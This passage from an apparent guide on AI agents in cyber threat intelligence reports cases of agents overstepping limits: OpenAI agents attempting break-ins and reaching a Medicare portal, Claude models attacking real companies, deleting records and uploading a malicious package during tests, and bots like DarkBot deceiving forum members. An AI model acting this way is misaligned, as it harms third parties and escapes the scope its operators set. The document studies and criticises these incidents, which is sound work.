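The clearest evidence that agents try to get past access barriers comes from sites unrelated to crime. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, examined public records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. It identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The agents were apparently using the scanner to reach data they couldn't get directly.

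On three occasions the agents also tried to break into the site that held the data. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May 2026, the public data service Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Each time, ordinary methods had already failed. The tasks were routine data retrieval, unrelated to cybersecurity.

The attempts were small, and Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any succeeded. But they could see only public records, so they can't rule out a success through private scans or some other route. They link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing match. They don't directly link the New Mexico attempt to that group.

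Cable and colleagues trace the agents' use of the scanner to at least 6 March. An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then went through another public service, and when that failed built a more elaborate workaround. Records from November 2025 show simpler attempts to fetch theme-park and Thai government data, but the evidence that these came from the same agents is weaker. Cable and colleagues say the sequence could mean that the agents learned to escalate during training, but that their evidence doesn't prove it.

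The study can't show how often agents behave like this. Its records come from a service that agents used as a workaround, so they leave out every agent that gave up or got its data in the normal way. OpenAI told the news site The Record that much of the activity overlapped with cases in its own review, which it expected to take months (Martin, 2026, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*). Transluce has since reported another failed attempt, on a US Department of Education website. It also found suspicious activity at other agencies, but could not clearly attribute some of that activity to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

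Keeping agents inside a test environment would not have prevented all of this. Fortune (2026) reported on earlier incidents in which researchers believed the agents had permission to use the web and so did not need to escape. Anyone who runs a collection agent on live sites gives it the same permission.

In a related incident in Australia on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian institute and turned to a government portal for Medicare statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

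Some security researchers doubted that this was a break-in. Martin reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no login, so the agent might have gone where the site sent it. OpenAI's notification and the agency's confirmation that a vulnerability existed make that explanation less likely. A guest entrance allows visitors to request statistics, but not to run their own instructions on the server. Australia's deputy prime minister said that the data was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence", but that nobody had asked the agent to climb it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

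### Claude models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude's task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

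Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name like its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and it was reachable from the network. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

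An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched nearby addresses, mistook other organisations' systems for targets meant for competitors, and broke in. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. During the incident, it clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems.

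These incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary collection than the Transluce study, because the models had been instructed to attack something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. But tests elsewhere have gone wrong in a similar way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through 122 attempts at simulated break-ins. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2026). Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, but none succeeded.

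Anthropic's experiments are useful to anyone writing limits for an agent. In one, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. In another, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task in every replay that started from the point where it discovered its target was gone.

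### Why an instruction to collect is not a limit

The analyst in Ohio gave the agent a goal but no rules about how to reach it. The agents in the Transluce study had tasks at least as innocent, and they tried to break in when ordinary requests failed, so telling an agent to collect information is not enough to keep it passive.

Criminal forums are a bad place to rely on such an instruction, because their administrators deliberately make automated requests fail. An agent working there will often face the kind of failed requests that preceded the attacks on the three data providers. A commercial product may well behave better than OpenAI's internal agents, and nobody has published how often collection agents try to break into criminal sites. But an operator who hasn't tested how its agent responds to a locked page has little reason to assume the agent won't try to get past it.

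Writing "do not bypass access controls" into the instructions should help, but the reminder experiment suggests that such a rule can become less effective as a task goes on. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A collection agent needs the internet, so its operator has to restrict the connection instead. The operator can set the browser to open only sites on an approved list, accept only credentials that the analyst has issued, and block requests that look like an attack. The agent should also be able to report "I could not get in" as an acceptable result.

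### Whether a criminal site's barriers deserve respect

The argument for ignoring these barriers on criminal sites is a serious one. The administrators of a market in stolen medical records have no legitimate interest in keeping defenders out, and their passwords protect the trade from the people it harms. Someone who got into the server might learn who the seller is, which hospital lost the records and who has already bought them. On this view, respecting the login gives a thief's privacy priority over the privacy of the 310,000 patients whose records were stolen.

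The argument persuades me that defenders owe the administrators of a criminal forum very little. The administrators' wish not to have the forum crawled has no moral weight of its own. If the agent reads slowly and the company's lawyers agree, I expect few people would object to it ignoring the forum's robots.txt file.

The Department points out that intruding on the forum's server could violate the privacy of innocent parties who may have websites on it. The forum's private messages may also contain details of victims who have already suffered one break-in, and an intruder can't know whose data is on the machine until it has begun to look.

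A break-in could also spoil a police investigation by alerting the administrators or altering records that prosecutors need. The Department recommends early contact with the FBI or the Secret Service partly so that a company doesn't accidentally interfere with an investigation. Police can seek the legal authority to enter the server, which is an authority a security company can't grant itself.

The law makes no general exception for computers that criminals use. The Department's warnings about stolen credentials and exploits are specifically about forums where people trade stolen data. A defender with good motives might escape prosecution, but those motives do not make the access authorised.

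The risk of error is a particularly strong objection to break-ins by AI agents. Tor hides where a site's server is, and the machine may belong to an ordinary hosting company or another hacking victim. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company largely because of the company's name. An agent allowed to break into criminals' systems must first decide which systems are theirs, and it could be wrong many times before anyone checks.

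The case for an exception looks strongest in an emergency, when a break-in might prevent the sale of the patients' records. Even then, the company would not know whether the seller had other copies, and the attack might prompt the seller to publish them. The company should instead take what it knows to the police. The delay may harm the patients, but letting each company's software decide when to break in would put many more people at risk.

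### The hospital listing behind a login

Suppose the forum hides its sale listings from visitors who haven't logged in, but lets anyone register with a username and password. After checking the forum's rules with the company's lawyers, the analyst can reasonably let the agent register under an invented name, with posting disabled. The agent would then have credentials that the forum issued.

The choice is harder if the forum has closed registration. The agent searches the company's archive again and finds a list of stolen passwords, including a forum member's. Logging in would take a few seconds and might answer the client's question, but it would be unauthorised access, even though the account probably belongs to a criminal. An agent set on finishing its task could regard the password as just another piece of intelligence.

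The agent could also use a stolen password on the wrong hospital's system. If the archive held a login for a hospital's records system, the agent might try it to check whether the patients in the advertisement were there. The client could authorise this test on its own system, but three other hospitals fit the seller's description and none of them has given permission. The company should therefore prevent the agent's browser from using any password found in the archive.

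If registration is closed, the agent should stop and briefly report that the listing is behind a login. If registration is open, the agent can register and read the listing. It then finds that the seller has added a line to the original advertisement inviting serious buyers to ask questions by private message.

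## Covert conversation with forum members

The seller of the hospital records now invites buyers to ask questions by private message. An agent that accepted would be practising elicitation, which means asking questions to get someone to reveal information without knowing why the questioner wants it. Unlike passive observation, elicitation produces new information. On a criminal forum it nearly always depends on deception, because few sellers would knowingly help a security company.

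Police and analysts have talked to forum members under false names for years, but one person can keep up only a few conversations at a time. Researchers have now used language models to hold such conversations on live sites. Their results show fairly well what the method yields, but provide much less evidence of how it affects the people who reply.

### How DarkBot decides what to say

Bossi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano built DarkBot, which joins public forum threads posing as an ordinary member. They judge it by the new threat intelligence that other members, not the bot itself, add to a thread after the bot first posts.

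Eleven agents in three blocks share the work. The agents in one block decide whether the bot should talk. They read the thread, reject irrelevant or forbidden subjects, check replies for manipulation, and screen each message before it goes out. The bot ends the conversation if someone accuses it of being a bot.

Another block decides what to ask by comparing the thread with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts over 200 attack techniques under 14 tactics, or broad aims such as getting into a network. One agent scores each tactic as a possible subject for the next question. The evidence already in the thread counts for 30% of the score, the chance of a useful reply for 25%, and the value of the likely answer for only 15%. A second agent turns the highest-scoring tactic into a question. If no tactic scores well enough, the bot stops posting.

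The last block handles concealment. It fits the question to the forum's tone and slang, and sends back drafts that sound like a machine.

Bossi and colleagues ran openly available models on their own hardware, so no forum text went to an AI company. Several of the agents used a model with its safety refusals removed, because standard models often refuse to discuss malware. DarkBot therefore relies largely on its screening agents to limit its behavior, and these did well but not perfectly when the team tested them separately.

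### What it learned in simulation and on live forums

The simulation used 100 real threads from CrimeBB, the Cambridge archive. DarkBot received only the opening post of each thread, and a language model played the other members. The model could answer only with the members' original replies, and only when DarkBot asked directly about something in them. The opening posts already contained 32.3% of the attack techniques in the full threads. DarkBot's questions raised this to 72.8%, while a single agent given the same instructions reached 51.4%. Dividing the work among specialised agents roughly doubled the gain over the single agent and used about a quarter more computation.

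Real forum members are less obliging than the simulated ones, who always answered a well-aimed question truthfully. DarkBot also asked about nine questions per thread in simulation but posted only about two messages per conversation on live forums. The 72.8% from the simulation is therefore a poor guide to what DarkBot would recover in practice.

The live trial covered 104 conversations and 213 messages on four forums. On BlackHatWorld, a forum on the ordinary web, the bot asked 103 questions in 33 threads and received 112 relevant replies. On Dread, a dark web forum, it asked 95 questions in 57 threads and received 42 relevant replies. The other 14 conversations, on two hacking forums, produced two responses, neither of them useful.

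No forum suspended the bot's accounts, no moderator intervened and no member openly accused it of being automated. This is good evidence that the bot did not stand out, but weaker evidence that members believed it was human, because a member who suspects a bot can ignore it. On Dread, 41 of the 57 threads received no relevant reply.

Some of the answers would have interested a defender. One member said they had got EDR-Freeze, a month-old technique for disabling security software, to work, though the software still detected it. Another, who was selling identity records stolen from an American credit-repair company, told the bot they still had live access to the company's database and collected new records every day. Someone who only read the advertisement would have learned of the theft but not that it was still going on, which is what the company most needed to know.

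### Twenty matched topics

Members might have volunteered the same information without the bot, so the live conversations do not show how much it contributed. To measure its effect, Bossi and colleagues wrote opening posts on 20 topics and published each one on both BlackHatWorld and Dread. DarkBot joined the discussion under only one copy of each post, and did so equally often on each forum. Over the next seven days, the team counted the items of threat intelligence, such as named tools, techniques, targets and web addresses, in other people's messages.

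The paper reports a mean gain of 3.85 items per topic (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 7.38, p = 0.033). But the totals it prints are 223 items in the threads with the bot and 154 in those without it, a difference of 69 over 20 topics, or 3.45 per topic. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which matters because the result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. If the totals are right, the interval might shift down by about 0.4, which would bring its lower end to roughly zero.

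People wrote 90 messages in the threads with the bot and 84 in the others, so DarkBot seems to have drawn more detailed answers, not many more of them. The most common kind of item was a defence that attackers were trying to evade. A passing mention of a CAPTCHA could count for as much as the name of a hacked company, so the average is a poor measure of how useful the extra information was.

The bot was also only partly responsible for the experiment's most striking disclosure, a member's account of using Google's Gemini to solve audio CAPTCHAs and create GitHub accounts in bulk. The team reported this to both companies. In the published excerpt, the member first mentions it in reply to the researchers' opening post, before DarkBot has written anything. The bot then obtained the details of the method. Nobody made a comparable disclosure in the matching thread, but both threads had the same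 opening post, so the bot can't account for the initial admission.

Writing those posts was itself a form of covert contact. The earlier simulation reused old threads, but here the researchers used invented identities to start 20 discussions about attacks and waited for strangers to join.

### DarkBot's rules and its practice

DarkBot works only in public threads, never downloads attachments, and stays out of forums that require payment, an invitation or proof of affiliation. It must avoid drugs, weapons, pornography, violence, and personal information about health or court cases. If a conversation reveals ongoing harm, such as an active breach, the researchers report it to those affected. A university ethics committee approved the study.

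The study's account of its contact with people is harder to accept. Bossi and colleagues write that it "does not attempt to identify, contact, or profile individual users", and they appeal to guidelines for observational research. Perhaps they mean that the bot never approached anyone outside a public thread, but it did question particular people about their own activities. When a member asked how to get past the security questions on Microsoft accounts for an "odd reason", the bot asked what the reason was. The member replied that they meant to take over valuable Xbox usernames and sell them. Guidelines written for researchers who only observe are little help in judging an exchange in which the bot drew a confession from someone.

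The team's treatment of private messages is similarly awkward. They limited automated conversation and data collection to public threads because members there know that others can read what they write. But after the trial, the researchers read by hand the unsolicited private messages that members had sent to the bot's accounts, which contained Telegram contacts, links to criminal services and a chat address. Reading them by hand did not break the rule against automated collection, but the reason for the rule still applied in full because the senders had deliberately left the public thread. They had also written only because they thought the bot was a person.

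The bot also went beyond the "clarifying or exploratory questions" that the ethics statement describes. It told the seller of identity records that it was "always looking for good fullz", slang for complete identity records. It told someone trying to log in to eBay through software that disguises a browser, "I'm using the same setup". Both statements were false, and no researcher wrote them. The team monitored the live conversations and never saw a need to intervene. The first statement would have sounded to the seller like it came from a customer, which raises a question of inducement as well as honesty.

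### LURE and the human who checks each message

*The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LURE, a system that posed as a customer of people selling sexual video chats on Telegram. Such services can be a cover for fraud and blackmail. LURE searched 98 groups and channels, found 120 accounts that seemed to be offering the service, and asked about prices in private conversations. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a researcher reviewed each message before it went out.

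Yao and colleagues count 53 people as engaged, although 15 never answered. Of the 38 who did, 30 disclosed a total of 62 payment methods, about two fifths of them inside images, which an ordinary text search would have missed. One person sent the researchers to an app called Mugua Video, which looked like a streaming service but sold sexual content and gambling and rewarded users for recruiting others. The remaining eight conversations stopped early. The researchers suspect these people recognised a bot, though none said so.

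Payment details could help a bank or a payment company find criminal accounts. But the study does not show how many of the 53 had cheated or blackmailed anyone. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that paid video sex is a legal grey area in many countries. Some of the people they call cybercriminals may have been selling what they advertised, and the conversations took up working time that the researchers never meant to pay for. The researchers bought nothing, did not save the photographs they received, and deleted their data at the end.

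The review was a real safeguard, but Yao and colleagues had to limit the study to just over 50 conversations so that they could read everything. Their long-term aim is to flood criminal networks with bots that waste the criminals' time. No team could read every message in a campaign of that size, so the researchers would have to give up the review that made the study acceptable.

### What happened when Reddit users found out

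Nobody knows how the people who talked to DarkBot or LURE would react to learning that they had been talking to an AI agent. The nearest evidence comes from Reddit, where researchers at the University of Zurich used covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. In this community of nearly four million, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary of their study, reports that they commented on 1,061 posts. For some posts, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as the human average, and no user raised the concern that an AI had written them.

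In the experiment described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful, but their accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The reviewers evidently looked for offensive or dangerous text and let false life stories through. Someone checking an agent's messages for LURE or a security company could make the same mistake, unless the instructions specify which lies are acceptable.

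The community's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, and complained. The experiment had broken their rule against AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers later decided not to publish their results. The university's ethics committee told Swissinfo that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

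| | DarkBot | LURE | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Public threads on four forums | Conversations with individual Telegram accounts | Public threads on Reddit |
| Role the AI played | Fellow forum member | Customer | Member with an invented life |
| Aim | Learn about attacks | Learn prices and payment details | Change opinions |
| Human check | Researchers monitored the live conversations | Researchers reviewed each message before sending | Researchers reviewed each comment |
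| Notice to the people involved | General privacy notice on a university website | None reported | Moderators told members afterwards |

The Zurich experiment was worse than DarkBot in important ways. It tried to change people's beliefs, profiled some of them, and used bots that posed as victims of abuse to win arguments. DarkBot asked questions and compiled no profiles. Most Reddit users have also done nothing to invite investigation, unlike people who sell stolen identities. But much of the anger on Reddit was about the secret use of bots in a community that had banned them, and that complaint could apply to any forum with the same rule.

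### The case for deceiving without consent

Bossi and colleagues give reasons for the deception that many operators could also use. Together the reasons make a respectable argument, but each is weaker than it looks. The researchers argue that obtaining consent from each member is impractical and would ruin the study, and that members already expect to talk to strangers under pseudonyms. They also argue that the bot's questions are unlikely to cause distress or material harm, and that better threat intelligence protects the public.

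Asking forum members for consent was practical in the ordinary sense, because the bot was already writing to them. However, an honest request would probably have ended the conversation. The Zurich researchers similarly said that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. A likely refusal is normally a reason to stop, since the purpose of asking is to let people refuse. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that "you have to be informed about potential risks, even if those risks are low". A notice on an Italian university's website meets a legal requirement, but hardly any forum member will have seen it.

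A better scientific reason for secrecy is that researchers cannot test whether people mistake a bot for a human after telling them it is a bot. But this reason applies only to the experiment. A security company that later uses such an agent will not be testing a hypothesis, and will be deceiving people simply because deception works.

The pseudonym argument does not establish that forum members expect software to ask them follow-up questions. They know that "darkfox92" is not a real name, and the more careful ones assume that police are reading, but they may still expect the questions to come from a person. Reddit's users have pseudonyms too, and they were still outraged. Bossi and colleagues saw the forums' moderators identify and suspend other accounts that were obviously automated. They mention this as evidence that DarkBot was convincing, but it is equally evidence that these communities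 did not accept bots.

The best argument for covert questioning is that someone who sells stolen patient records is wronging the patients, and has no fair complaint if a defender uses deception to stop the sale. Most people would accept lying to a burglar about whether anybody is home for much the same reason. This argument does not depend on consent being difficult to get. It justifies deceiving the seller about that sale, but does not give an agent general permission to deceive everyone on the forum.

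### Members who are not criminals

On this argument, an operator needs to know whom the agent is deceiving, and DarkBot's operators often could not have known. BlackHatWorld members mostly discuss search engine optimisation (getting websites to rank higher in search results), commercial services and technical advice. Some break the rules of the platforms they use, and a few probably do worse, but a person can spend years there without committing a crime. The excuse for deception was therefore weakest on BlackHatWorld, which supplied 112 of the 154 relevant replies (73%) from the two main forums. Bossi and colleagues do not report asking its moderators for permission. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView said they gladly helped researchers who approached them beforehand.

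Dread is best known for discussion of darknet markets, many of which sell drugs. DarkBot was forbidden to discuss drugs and excluded threads about them, but it could still talk to people who use them. Someone who came to Dread to buy drugs and then joined a conversation about hacked accounts would pass the filter. Anything they told the bot would be public, along with everything else they had written under that name, and police or a blackmailer could connect the posts. The Justice Department's guidance excludes drug forums, so an American company could not safely rely on it when using Dread.

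An operator could limit the deception by letting the agent question only people who have already offered something criminal, such as stolen data or access to a company's network. That rule would allow it to question the seller of the credit-repair records but not a BlackHatWorld member asking about website traffic. It would have ruled out many of DarkBot's conversations but probably few of its most valuable ones.

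### How small the harm is, and who benefits

One covert question usually does little harm, because the member loses only a few minutes. But the evidence that DarkBot did no harm is mainly that it received no bans, accusations or hostile replies, which shows only that few people noticed it. Nobody asked the members afterwards how they felt, which a psychologist would normally do after deceiving a volunteer.

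Some of the harm would appear only with wider use. One researcher with a false name makes little difference to a forum, but if every security company ran a hundred agents under false names, members could no longer assume that anyone who took an interest in them was real. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised this worry about r/ChangeMyView, asking whether people would trust that they were not talking to bots. That loss of trust might be welcome on a market for stolen data, and Yao and colleagues hope for this effect, but it would harm a forum where newcomers also ask honest questions about security.

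Covert conversation can also produce false intelligence. Software that scores text for signs of AI gave BlackHatWorld members an average of 27.58% and DarkBot 6.87%. Such detectors are unreliable, but Bossi and colleagues think the members' scores may reflect automation or help from AI. If so, agents may soon sometimes question other agents and record their invented answers as intelligence.

The public benefits only if somebody passes the information on. The researchers told Google and GitHub about the CAPTCHA method, and both could act on it. An operator that justifies deception as a way to protect the public should likewise warn the victims it discovers, whether or not they are clients.

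Given these objections, covert questioning is defensible in fewer cases than DarkBot used it for. An agent should use it only when the person has given clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, reading alone has failed to answer the question, and the answer is likely to help an identifiable victim. The agent should also tell as few lies as the purpose allows. Keeping quiet about being an AI misleads people less than claiming to be a buyer, and both are easier to defend than inventing a history of abuse. A language model does not reliably keep to such distinctions when generating natural-sounding conversation, so the operator has to write them down and check that the model follows them.

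### When an agent must say that it is an AI

Failing to disclose that an agent is an AI can now be illegal in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use, to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A company that builds an agent for its own use in the Union counts as a provider. If it breaches this duty, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized business.

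Operators could easily get this date wrong because of a late change to the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave existing systems until 2 December to meet a separate requirement to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. The delay did not cover systems that talk to people, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and both duties now apply.

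The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the duty means for agents. An agent that is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It must also disclose its nature when someone asks. DarkBot leaves when accused, which avoids an outright lie but would not meet this standard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

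The Act exempts systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. The Commission gives an "AI-undercover agent" as an example. The exception can cover public authorities other than the police, but a law must authorise the activity and specify its purposes and circumstances. A private security company investigating a theft for a client will usually have no such legal authorisation, so it would have to disclose that its agent is an AI where a police force might not have to.

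The Act separately exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers build a talking AI to learn whether people can distinguish it from a human, and they need not tell those people what it is. DarkBot's trial closely resembles this example, and at least some of its conversations took place before the disclosure duty applied. But the exemption ends when someone uses the same system for another purpose. If a security company adopted DarkBot to gather intelligence for clients, it could not claim the exemption on the basis of DarkBot's university origins. Research ethics and data protection law still apply to exempt systems, so the exemption does not resolve any of the objections about consent.

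A human intermediary can also affect whether the law requires disclosure. The European Commission does not require it when a person is the main party to the conversation and properly reviews and sends the AI-written messages, but it warns against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. An analyst who reads, edits and sends a draft is probably the main party, while one who approves forty messages an hour without reading the replies probably isn't. LURE's researchers reviewed every message, but the model carried on the conversation, so a similar project in Europe would be hard to classify.

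An American company may also fall under these rules, since the Act can cover providers abroad whose system's output is used in the Union. The Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use there should not be enough by itself to bring a provider under the Act. On a forum that hides members' locations, a company may not be able to tell whether its agent is writing to someone in the Union.

### A question for the seller

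The agent in the hospital case drafts a private message to the seller: "Very interested. Which hospital is it, and can you get more?" The message is a reasonable way to get an answer, but the company should not send it. "Very interested" is a lie, because the company does not want to buy the records. Asking whether the seller can get more could pass for solicitation and might encourage the seller to steal more records.

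DarkBot's rules would have prohibited this conversation because it would be private and involve personal health information. That is a good default for a research project, which can choose another thread. The company has less choice, because 310,000 patients may be at risk and the advertisement is its only lead.

It can still try more honest methods before it deceives anyone. The client can look for signs of a break-in on its own systems, and the company can warn the other three hospitals that fit the description. The company should also tell the police, who may have legal powers of deception that it lacks. If these steps settle the matter, nobody needs to write to the seller.

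Suppose they don't. The seller has openly offered stolen records, so deceiving them about this sale is easier to justify than questioning an unknown forum member. The analyst replaces the agent's draft with one question: "Which records software did these come from?" Each hospital knows which software it uses, so the answer could rule some out. The seller can answer without sharing patient data or committing another crime. The question still misleads the seller, who invited questions only from serious buyers, but the analyst doesn't invent a story to go with it.

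The analyst should send the message personally, after the company's lawyers have seen it, and should decide in advance when to end the conversation. If the seller asks who is writing, the analyst can leave the conversation rather than make something up. The agent can watch for a reply but should not be able to answer it.

The seller replies within the hour, does not name the software, and says that serious buyers can find everything they need in the free sample.

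## Collecting and using stolen data

The seller's free sample contains 1,000 patient records. Opening it is probably the quickest way to learn which hospital they came from, but none of the patients agreed to let a security company read their records.

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) defines data of illicit origin as data obtained by exploiting a weakness in a computer system, through an accidental disclosure by its owner, or through an unauthorised leak by a person with access. The patients' records meet this definition whether a hacker broke in, an administrator left a database open or a nurse copied the files. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) uses the narrower term "hacked data", which requires illicit access to a computer or network and so might exclude the nurse's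 copies. The broader term is more useful for a collection agent, which can rarely tell how a seller obtained the data.

There is a lot of stolen data. According to Forum INCYBER's *Baromètre des fuites de données personnelles* (2026), organisations notified the French data protection regulator, CNIL, of 8,613 personal data breaches in the year to September 2025, 46% more than the year before. Health was among the sectors affected.

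### Seeing, copying, keeping and analysing

People who argue about "using" stolen data often treat four acts as one: seeing a record, copying it, keeping it after the immediate task is over, and analysing it to learn something new. Seeing a patient's diagnosis invades her privacy even if the analyst soon forgets it. Copying a record creates another copy that a thief could steal, and the risk lasts for as long as the analyst's company keeps it. Analysis can reveal things that no single record shows, such as the name of a patient identified only by a number.

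The law may also treat analysing stolen data differently from downloading it. In ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, Ienca says scientists may lawfully analyse hacked data that someone else has put in a public repository. The legality of downloading it is less clear, because some jurisdictions might treat that as possessing stolen property. He knew of no scientist who had faced charges for it.

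"Look but don't save" is a sensible instruction for a human analyst, who can read a record without deliberately saving it, but an AI agent can't follow it unless its operator changes the software around the model. A language model can read only text that other software has already fetched and passed to it, so once an agent has looked at a sample of stolen data, its operator holds at least one copy and probably a second in the session log.

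### How researchers have justified using stolen data

Thomas and colleagues, at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, examined more than 20 peer-reviewed papers and a few other works based on data of illicit origin. They started with papers they knew and found others by searching and by following citations to and from them. They concentrated on work that raised interesting ethical issues, and acknowledge that the choice was subjective. The data included malware code, leaked passwords, the databases of criminal forums and attack-for-hire services, classified documents, and the Panama Papers, which came from a law firm that set up offshore companies.

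They recorded which of five justifications each paper gave: other researchers had already published work on the data, the data were public, the research did no additional harm, criminals were already using the data, or the research was impossible without them. They also looked for three safeguards: storing the data securely, protecting people's identities, and sharing the data only under controlled conditions. The harms they coded included exposing sensitive information, identifying people, helping attackers, and endangering the researchers. The benefits included better defences, reproducible results, and evidence available nowhere else.

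Of 28 papers, only two reported approval from an ethics board, and both needed it because they also involved surveys or other work with people. Two more reported an exemption, and 24 did not mention a board. One of the exempt papers stated that its data contained no personally identifiable information, although the databases probably included email addresses. Only four papers discussed controlled sharing. Researchers were generally more willing to describe the benefits of their work than the harms.

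Twelve papers had an ethics section, but Thomas and colleagues had selected papers partly because they discussed ethics, so the share in the whole field was probably lower. The study is also nine years old. Its more lasting findings are that researchers using the same data gave different justifications, and that exemptions rested on the absence of "human subjects". *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, a short summary of the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, recommends thinking about "human participants" instead. This would cover every patient in the sample, as would the Menlo Report's approach.

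Precedent was the weakest of the five justifications, because the earlier work may have been unethical or may have used the data quite differently. A company relies on the same argument when it lets its agent open leaked files because its competitors do.

### Whether stolen data become public

Password researchers have often argued that leaked lists are already available to anyone, including attackers, so studying them can only help defenders. This argument is fairly persuasive when the research ignores individuals, such as when a researcher counts how many people chose "123456" without learning anything about any of them.

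A patient spoke to her doctor in confidence, even if a thief later publishes her record. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2012 panel of experts who agreed that research on public data may still need an ethics board's approval, because the data may identify people. Stolen data also varies in how public it is. Any registered member of the forum can open the hospital sample, but the seller has not released the other 309,000 records.

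In *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data*, Poor and Davidson (2016) describe their disagreement over whether to use stolen data. They studied crowdfunding and had wanted data from Patreon, a site where people pay artists regular sums, but the company did not answer their email. In October 2015, hackers published about 15 gigabytes of data from the site, including private messages and passwords. One researcher thought the data was now as public as a newspaper archive. The other disagreed, and they eventually decided not to use it.

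The researchers had wanted only the project data that Patreon had displayed publicly before the hack. However, they doubted that they could reliably separate it from the private data, and they might have seen private messages while cleaning the files. An agent told to keep only the public parts of a leak has the same problem, because it has to process the private parts to identify them.

### Whether further use does further harm

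One argument for using stolen records, even if they are still private, is that the theft has already done the damage. If an analyst counts the records on an encrypted machine and deletes them the same day, the patients will probably never be affected. Thomas and colleagues accept this argument only when the research identifies nobody and the researchers store the data securely.

Much of the harm from a leak can come later, when people search the data. In 2015 hackers published data on users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and other people used it to expose those users. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues report in *Ethical Conundrums* (2025) that the exposure led to relationship breakdowns, suicides, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality. A record of an HIV diagnosis or a psychiatric admission could do comparable damage.

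Having private data read can also be a harm in itself. Most people would object to a stranger reading their psychiatric notes, even if nothing came of it. It is less clear whether they should object as much to software reading them. Thomas and colleagues describe an argument by Nigel Inkster, a former director in Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, that collecting everybody's data is not mass surveillance if only computer programs process it. This is plausible for a program that compares two lists and reports a number, but much less so for a language model, which can summarise a patient's history and answer an analyst's questions about it.

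The same leaked data can support different services. Have I Been Pwned tells people whether a leak includes their details, never gives out passwords, and reveals personal information only after checking that the person controls the email address. LeakedSource sold scrambled passwords, and sometimes the recovered originals, to anyone who paid. Thomas and colleagues regard Have I Been Pwned as ethical and LeakedSource as clearly unethical. A security company that holds leaked records should likewise have to justify both how securely it stores them and what its agent lets people learn from them.

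### Whether nothing else would answer the question

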